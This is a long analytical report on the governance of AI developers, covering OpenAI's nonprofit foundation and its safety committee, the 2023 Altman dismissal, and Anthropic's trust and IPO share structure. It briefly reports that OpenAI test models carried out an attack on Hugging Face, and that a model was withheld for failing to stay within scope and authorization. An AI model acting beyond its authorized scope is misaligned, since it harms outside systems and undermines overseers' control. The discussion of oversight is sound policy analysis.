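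No one outside Google could enforce its promise about weapons either. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles by pointing to global competition in AI and arguing that democracies should lead it. Their argument is reasonable, and many people who fear Chinese military AI agree with it. Still, Google's managers could make the change without a shareholder vote or anyone else's consent. A public benefit corporation could have done the same, unless it had written the pledge into its charter.

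### Does a company's legal structure change what it does?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute. All three claim in almost the same words to be working for humanity, but their structures differ. Google's parent is an ordinary for-profit company, OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company with capped profits and then to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque compares each structure with the company's conduct to see whether the structure made a difference.

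Lévesque concludes that it did not make enough of one. The companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", because building AI takes more money than a company can raise on its mission alone. Even Anthropic, with $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announced the report, predicts that stock market listings will weaken the companies' incentives to put their missions first. It adds that listings give outsiders new tools, including shareholder campaigns and the disclosure duties in securities law.

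OpenAI is the best evidence for this. Investors had not elected the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 and had no vote to remove them, the protection that nonprofit control is supposed to give. The directors still lost to the staff and to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier. An investor that supplies the money and the computers can evidently have great influence without a seat on the board. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Law Review survey, takes the directors' defeat as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* says OpenAI has been a "Microsoft satellite" since Microsoft's first investment in 2019.

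DeepMind's history and Google's deleted weapons pledge show only what can happen to a company's ideals when no structure protects them. DeepMind's history can't show that such a structure fails under pressure, because DeepMind never got the one its founders wanted. xAI, which Lévesque's comparison leaves out, would have been a stronger example, because it had the special legal form and gave it up.

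Anthropic is the hardest case for Lévesque's claim that the companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". It refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and kept refusing after the department threatened its business with defence contractors. The refusal may have helped its reputation and might pay off later, but if every costly decision counts as an investment, no evidence could contradict the claim. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, which fits Lévesque's account better.

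The refusal doesn't prove that Anthropic's structure works, either. Amodei and his colleagues may have refused because they believed it was right, and the directors of an ordinary company could lawfully have made the same choice. We can't tell how much of the three companies' behaviour comes from their legal form, because they also differ in size, age, leadership and wealth. Their behaviour does support Lévesque's more modest claim that structure alone will not hold a company to its mission. The evidence that structure matters would be stronger if directors whom investors could not remove had stopped managers from releasing a model and then kept their seats.

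## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit

OpenAI comes close to supplying that evidence. The nonprofit's safety committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, still has his post, and investors can't remove him. But the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the best reason to doubt such arrangements.

### A charity that needed investors

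OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no shareholders to press it for profits, but it also can't raise money by selling shares. Training large models soon cost more than donors were giving.

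In 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' profits. Any profit above 100 times an investor's stake would go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, so someone who put in $10 million could make at most $1 billion. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit also reserved AGI for itself. Microsoft, the main investor, had rights only to OpenAI's other technology, so the nonprofit could keep AGI off the market if that seemed best for humanity.

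In September 2024 the press reported that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI confirmed the plan in December. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a rich charity working on health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough capital any other way.

But a charity's directors can't give away its assets as they please, because state attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people they serve. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described those people as "all of humanity". She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, investigated, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices.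 The revised restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The campaign Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the December plan, compared the three arrangements in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
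| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the limits | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit's special authority over AGI | Yes | No | No |

The group called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the old profit limits or of the right to more shares. The loss of authority over AGI is clearer, because Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach human-level intelligence. The Foundation can no longer reserve such a model for humanity just by declaring it AGI.

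### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and they gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only just before the public did.

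Brockman resigned within hours. Investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to change their minds, but the directors appointed a second interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft, and Microsoft offered to hire their colleagues too. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

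The directors still had all their legal rights, but if the staff left, they would govern a company with almost nobody to run it, while Microsoft would have the people, the computers and a licence to much of the technology. Late on Tuesday they agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him, including Bret Taylor, who now chairs both the Foundation and the company.

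Employees had more than one reason to revolt. Many were loyal to Altman, and their letter complained that the board had never given them written evidence. A former employee later testified at a trial, in testimony reprinted by Sarkari Forms, that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a sale OpenAI was arranging of their shares, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". A charity's directors can reasonably think that way, but they could hardly expect employees with savings in the company to agree.

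OpenAI then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said the cause had been a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. It also said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month. OpenAI has never published the full review, and Stokel-Walker writes that the details of the dispute remain contested.

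Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary implies, because part-time directors learn about safety largely from the chief executive. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in May 2026, jurors heard McCauley's testimony that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct if the lawyer's account was accurate, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury found for Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right in 2023, because the jury was deciding only Musk's claims.

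The directors made unusually bad use of their position, so I would give the episode less weight than people often do as evidence that a nonprofit can't control a rich company.

The board took the most drastic step open to it, surprised Microsoft, the supplier it depended on, and gave the staff no reason that anyone could evaluate. If the directors had instead refused to release one dangerous model and shown employees the test results, many of the same people might have backed them. But even a board with better reasons would be in trouble if the staff and Microsoft disagreed with it.

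### The powers the nonprofit has now

The current rules come mainly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring, and from a similar statement by Delaware. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

The Foundation holds special Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them "at any time", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

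Investors gained a power in 2025 that they lacked in 2023. Holders of two thirds of the company's shares can now remove directors too, though other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's own shares count in that vote. If it owns a fraction f of the company, every share has one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, the part of the remaining shares that must vote in favour is

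(2/3) ÷ (1 − f)

Adding the 26 per cent that the Foundation held at the restructuring brings this to about 90 per cent. Microsoft held 27 per cent, so no removal could succeed without its votes. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, which limits investors' power, but they could still remove a director who angered them.

The second main concession is that OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Delaware law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance those interests with others. An investor who sued because OpenAI had delayed a model for safety reasons would have a very weak case.

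The third is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the Foundation's board. When OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Kolter was joining the committee, Altman was also a member. He left the next month, when OpenAI reorganised it as an independent committee chaired by Kolter. The SSC oversees safety in the development and deployment of models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that has passed the company's own tests. Its chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board meetings and must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive.

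The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the mission or in its right to appoint directors. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent. The committee's authority has less protection, because the Foundation only has to notify the attorney general before making a material change to it.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, another change that alarmed critics. This probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

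### How a model gets released

Astra, the model whose release OpenAI slowed in August 2026, is an example of the process. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses how dangerous a model could be and recommends safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

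The advisory group only makes recommendations. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The SSC can then overrule a decision to release it.

It is unclear exactly how the last step works. Under the memorandum, the committee has "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. This could mean that a release must wait for the committee's approval, or only that the committee may object, in which case a model could be released while the committee was busy or undecided. A contract between the Foundation and the company settles the question, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

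The process also focuses on releases, while the July attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee oversees development too, so it could presumably have asked for better sandboxes or monitoring. But the strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release, and it doesn't say whether the committee can stop a training run or a test.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript and finds his account encouraging.

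This sworn testimony is real evidence, but its weight depends on facts that Kolter didn't give, such as which models he meant, how long the delays lasted and what they cost. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Managers would find it much easier to accept a week's delay to finish a test than a six-month delay while a rival took OpenAI's customers.

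Kolter was speaking in May, before the summer's troubles. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reported that in late September OpenAI scrapped the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". That costly decision counts in OpenAI's favour. It would also count in favour of the nonprofit if the committee had insisted on it, but it is unclear whether the committee was involved.

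### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

In September 2026 the group Not For Private Gain reviewed the structure's first ten months. Its authors work for two advocacy organisations and consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. Even so, they found OpenAI compliant, or presumed it was, on most of the concessions. They mainly criticised how independent the overseers are, who helps them, and what they are supposed to oversee.

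Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. As Foundation directors they must serve the mission, but on the company's board they must also serve investors, except on safety matters. If the Foundation's board used its power to dismiss the company's directors, it would mostly be dismissing its own members. Ellen Aprill, the law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, thinks the agreement gives stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier plan, but says of directors with two roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

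Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Two who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned Cerebras shares. The company's board itself decides which directors count as independent.

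OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since a separate board that met rarely and knew little about the business might be easy to mislead, and directors who sit on both boards see more. The memorandum requires annual training, which is supposed to help them keep their two duties apart. But the company's own compliance chief helps to provide the training, and directors who complete it will still know how a delay would affect the share price.

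Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The Foundation had no chief executive in September, and its known hires were for grant-making and general operations. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

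Taylor's description fits how OpenAI is staffed. Kolter told the court that about 200 people at the company work on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026), and the committee can question them. But they answer to Altman. If they missed a danger, or their managers played one down, the committee would need its own staff to notice. The Foundation could fix this fairly easily, because under the memorandum the company must lend it staff and technology free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, so a lack of committee staff would largely be the directors' own choice.

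The third complaint may matter most. The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right both apply to "safety and security" decisions, and OpenAI has never said publicly what those are. Releasing a model is surely one. The Pentagon contract might be another, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had reviewed it. Lobbying against a safety law could affect the public as much as any single release, and the group regretted in its 2025 statement that the rule doesn't explicitly cover it. Managers who wanted to avoid the committee could do so without defying it, by classifying a decision as commercial.

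The Foundation also has a financial reason to want rapid growth. If the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, the Foundation receives extra shares. A 26 per cent stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring its value to about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. OpenAI rightly says that this ties the Foundation's resources to the company's success, and the Foundation plans to give at least $25 billion to medical research and to making society more resilient to AI. But a director who wants to fund medical research could sincerely come to see a fast launch as part of the mission.

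### Christiano's appointment and the missing report

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on making models act as people intend, and he later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He also joined the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

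*OpenAI Report Card* called Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, and suggested that it was partly a response to the anger over Hugging Face. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano fits that description. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on course to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three, and described those figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

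Christiano added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Readers who replied doubted how much he could do. One pointed out that most of the danger comes before any release. Another asked whether he would speak up if things went wrong, because he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned it publicly. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it and said that he owned no OpenAI shares. Outsiders can do little more than watch whether he stays and what he says if he leaves.

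The committee's work would be easier to judge if OpenAI published the report it promised. Under the memorandum, the company must report publicly "at least annually" on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found no such report in September and asked for one explaining when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and what it knew before the July attack. None seems to have appeared by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. That is a poor start to annual reporting, though OpenAI may dispute that the report is late because the memorandum sets no exact date.

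California Attorney General Bonta, who negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to supervise. It quotes a sentence from Christiano's statement to show how serious the danger was. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

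### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise was meant to prevent a final race in which nobody had time for safety precautions.

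If people could rely on it, this promise would do more to reduce competitive pressure than anything else in OpenAI's structure. A leading developer could slow down for safety tests without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI, careful enough and devoted to the right values, and few companies would judge their main competitor so favorably. Altman has also said he expects to have a system he would call AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026, so he may believe that no one else will reach AGI first.

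Keeping the promise would also be very expensive. As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, which it might struggle to pay for if it stopped competing. Investors and employees would lose much of the value of their shares. In 2023, when that value was also at stake, their pressure helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Competition authorities might object to two leading developers joining forces, as might anyone who worries about a single company having the strongest AI to itself.

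The attorneys general required the company to adopt the Charter, which contains the promise, as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain points out, however, that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of "Principles", which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with the present and less with a future AGI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September with the promise intact, but OpenAI had said little about what would trigger it or how it would work.

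### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026, aiming for a valuation above $1 trillion, according to the research firm Sacra. In August its finance chief told staff to expect a listing by 2027. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety.

A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The Foundation keeps its power to appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can give them up. New investors would buy ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain has nevertheless asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would both remain in force after a listing. A prospectus would be the natural place for OpenAI to confirm this, and it might also disclose there, for the first time, what the committee's approval right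 covers.

The Foundation's protection against investors would probably weaken over time. Its stake shrinks when the company issues new shares, and it may have to sell some of its own shares to pay for grants. If its stake fell from 26 to 15 per cent, the share of other shareholders' votes needed to remove a director would fall from about 90 to about 78 per cent. Microsoft's stake would shrink as well, and if it shrank enough, the other investors could remove a director without Microsoft's votes, though they still could not choose the replacement.

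If OpenAI were listed, the kind of pressure its board faced in 2023 would also come faster. The directors announced Altman's dismissal on a Friday afternoon, and most investors could do little more than make phone calls until after the weekend. If a listed OpenAI's committee halted a major release, the share price could fall within minutes, and every employee paid in shares would see how far it had fallen.

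## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and a public listing

Anthropic has already gone public, a step that OpenAI put off. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They opened at $111.50, up from a sale price of $83, and for a while the company was worth more than $2 trillion, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

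The new shareholders can't outvote the people who already controlled Anthropic. A trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the company's seven co-founders can decide who fills the other three seats. Investors who wanted less caution would therefore lose most disputes with the company. The outcome of a dispute between the trust and the founders is much harder to predict.

### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

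In 2023 Anthropic justified the trust with an economic argument. A company's customers and suppliers can bargain with it over terms, but people harmed by a weapon that its AI helped someone build have no contract with it and can't bargain. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider those people's interests, but only shareholders can elect the directors or sue them. Anthropic therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to people who wouldn't gain from its profits.

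The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five seats, for trustees who own no stock in Anthropic. It is a purpose trust, so the trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. An early version appeared in Anthropic's 2021 funding documents, and lawyers looked for weaknesses in it before the company adopted the final form.

That purpose is less demanding than the trust's name suggests. The trustees must see that Anthropic balances investors' returns against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, as its directors are already required to do. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must not consider shareholders' finances in safety decisions. An Anthropic trustee who accepted a profitable but risky release could argue, with some justification, that the job was to weigh profit against those other interests.

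Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that its leaders had reason to test models carefully instead of rushing to be first. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus for the listing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors. The company must also warn them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

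Trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets, or when the effort would clearly far exceed the benefit, according to an article by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Before releasing a model, Anthropic also sends the trustees its reports on the model's dangerous abilities and the protections around it. Ordinary shareholders don't get this kind of access. But a release report may not cover what a model did in a test months earlier, and trustees can't ask about an incident they don't know happened.

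### The people on the trust

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected their own successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive, and each serves a one-year term. One of the original five was Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. By October 2026 one seat was empty and only Neil "Buddy" Shah remained from the original group. Shah chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg lists the other three trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

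These trustees are accomplished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Governance experience may be enough for choosing directors, since Bernanke and Shah have spent years judging whether people can run large institutions. It would help less if a director told the trust that a worrying test result was not serious. The trustees would then need someone who understood the test and didn't work for the managers who had approved it.

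Trustees do not gain if the share price rises, because they "hold no equity in Anthropic", as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Bernanke's appointment. But they can be loyal to the company for reasons other than money. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had earlier helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to Claude. That is not a conflict of interest, and he may be an excellent trustee. But trustees who choose their successors in consultation with the chief executive will tend to find candidates who already think well of the company.

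### A majority that lasted a few weeks

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis on the blog AI Lab Watch, dated the final increase to November 2024.

Seventeen months later, on 14 April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. They held four of the seven seats. The company had introduced the trust to the public about two and a half years earlier.

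Then Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October. So its directors were a majority for less than seven weeks, and for at least the next four months they held three of the six filled seats. The prospectus calls them a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which is accurate because that count includes vacant seats.

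The trust has been slow to make appointments before. In 2024 *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticised it for not having replaced two departed trustees or filled an empty seat on the board. Finding a good director takes time, and a hasty choice could be worse than none. But appointing directors is almost the only power the trust has, and it forgoes part of that power for as long as a seat stays empty.

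### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of company stock. Some carry a claim on the company's profits, and others only give a particular group votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the founders also own some | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
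| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

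The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. In 2023 Anthropic gave investors their own board seat so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future", but they no longer have one. Together, the trust and the founders can now elect every director.

The founders couldn't have kept control in the way that Zuckerberg has, because they own too little of the company. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, and together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, which would leave them with about 2 per cent. With ten-vote shares like Zuckerberg's, a group that owned a fraction s of the company would have this part of the vote:

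10s ÷ (1 + 9s)

For s = 0.02 this comes to about 17 per cent, far short of a majority. The Class F share gives them 50.1 per cent however much stock they own, and issuing new stock does not reduce that figure.

That has one advantage for safety. Founders who had to keep their shares to keep their votes would have a strong reason to care about the share price, but Anthropic's founders can give the money away and stay in charge. However, a founder who has done so also loses little if a bad decision ruins the company.

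### If every shareholder opposed a delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would earn billions of dollars but delays its release for six months because of a safety problem, and every public shareholder objects.

The company's managers and board decide on matters such as the delay, so public shareholders don't vote on it. Shareholders can try to replace directors at the next annual meeting, but only the trust can remove four of the seven. The founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote on the other three, enough to outvote everyone else. According to the prospectus, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter."

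The founders could lose that advantage by disagreeing. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, so a shareholder campaign with 60 per cent of the Class A votes would win the whole election. This becomes more likely once a founder has left, because six people can tie on a yes-or-no question, while seven can't if they all vote. Even if the founders deadlocked, the public would win three seats at most, and the trust's four directors could keep the delay in place.

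So the delay survives the vote. The investors could still sue, but they would probably lose. They could also sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees, who own stock and can leave for a rival. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reported in October that the planned listing would put increasing pressure on the company's unusual structure. A falling share price is the most likely source of that pressure.

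A long delay would also strain the company's finances. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could pay its staff for years without having to please anyone. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can meet only if its sales keep growing. Amazon and Google sell it much of that computing power and also compete with it. Their shares carry no votes, but either company could influence Anthropic without them, as Microsoft influenced OpenAI in 2023.

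Protection from investors also doesn't remove the pressure to keep up with rivals. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan and warns that the company will lose to competitors if it doesn't build it. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Founders who believe they will lose unless they keep up may choose to hurry even if no investor asks them to.

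### If the directors disagreed about a release

Suppose the trust's four directors want to hold a model back, and the other three, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, want to release it. If every seat is filled, the trust's directors win by four votes to three.

With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote is three to three. Under the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest, according to loops. Amodei would then release the model. One resignation would have turned a defeat for management into a victory, without anyone changing or breaking a rule. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing, so the tie-break may no longer exist. If so, a motion that ties would normally fail, and the result would depend on whether the board was voting to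 release the model or to stop it.

If it had time, the trust could fill the seat and win the vote. But it may have trouble agreeing on whom to appoint, because one of its own seats is empty and its four members could split two against two.

All this assumes that the directors get to vote. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for management to take such decisions to the board. If there is none, Amodei or his staff could release a model that the four directors would have stopped, and the directors might discuss it only afterwards. A board can order its managers to ask permission in future and dismiss a chief executive who ignores the order, but only if it knows about the model.

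The board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the prospectus. Both hold trust-appointed seats, so neither owes his place to the founders. But both serve part-time, Narasimhan also runs a drug company, and neither has a background in AI research. An AI researcher chairs OpenAI's committee, which can halt a release under an agreement with two states. It is unclear whether Anthropic's committee could do the same.

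Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, also sits on its nominating and governance committee, which deals with who joins the board. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that work, but it exempts companies that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust exists to check Anthropic's managers, but its power has the side effect of allowing one of them, Amodei, to serve on this committee.

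The strongest step the trust could take would be to have its directors dismiss Amodei. With all four seats filled, those directors appear to have the legal power to do so. OpenAI's directors had the same power and used it to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they had to take him back. Anthropic's trustees would face a founder whose colleagues control the other seats and whose employees became rich under him. They would need a very clear case for dismissing him and would have to explain it in public.

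### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust arrangement an experiment, and its lawyers described three ways to change it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to a board majority. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required supermajority was to rise as the trust's power grew.

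Critics disliked the failsafe from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that shareholders might be able to overrule or abolish the trust, and that outsiders couldn't tell how easily because the terms were unpublished. The company's charter partly answered this question in 2024. One route to changing the trust required, among other conditions, a majority of the founders' voting stock and a majority of the shares sold in an early funding round. Neither the founders nor the investors could use that route to remove the trust without the other group's support.

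loops found that by September 2026 the charter no longer contained a way for shareholders to override the trust. The Class T share could be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. loops concluded that the override must now be in the trust agreement, the private document that governs the trustees. That agreement was not public on 7 October, and neither was a separate voting agreement that the trust has apparently joined and that might restrict whom it can appoint. loops hoped that the listing would make both public.

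Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus later that month, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. This is plausible, since it would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock for employees that has no financial value and carries votes only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. It would also mean that outside investors, who once had a part in the failsafe, no longer do. But the prospectus cover doesn't list the limited matters, and the strength of the protection depends on how many of the employees' votes the founders would need. A popular chief executive could probably get half of them in a week, but if the founders needed nine tenths, a determined minority of safety researchers could stop them from overruling the trust.

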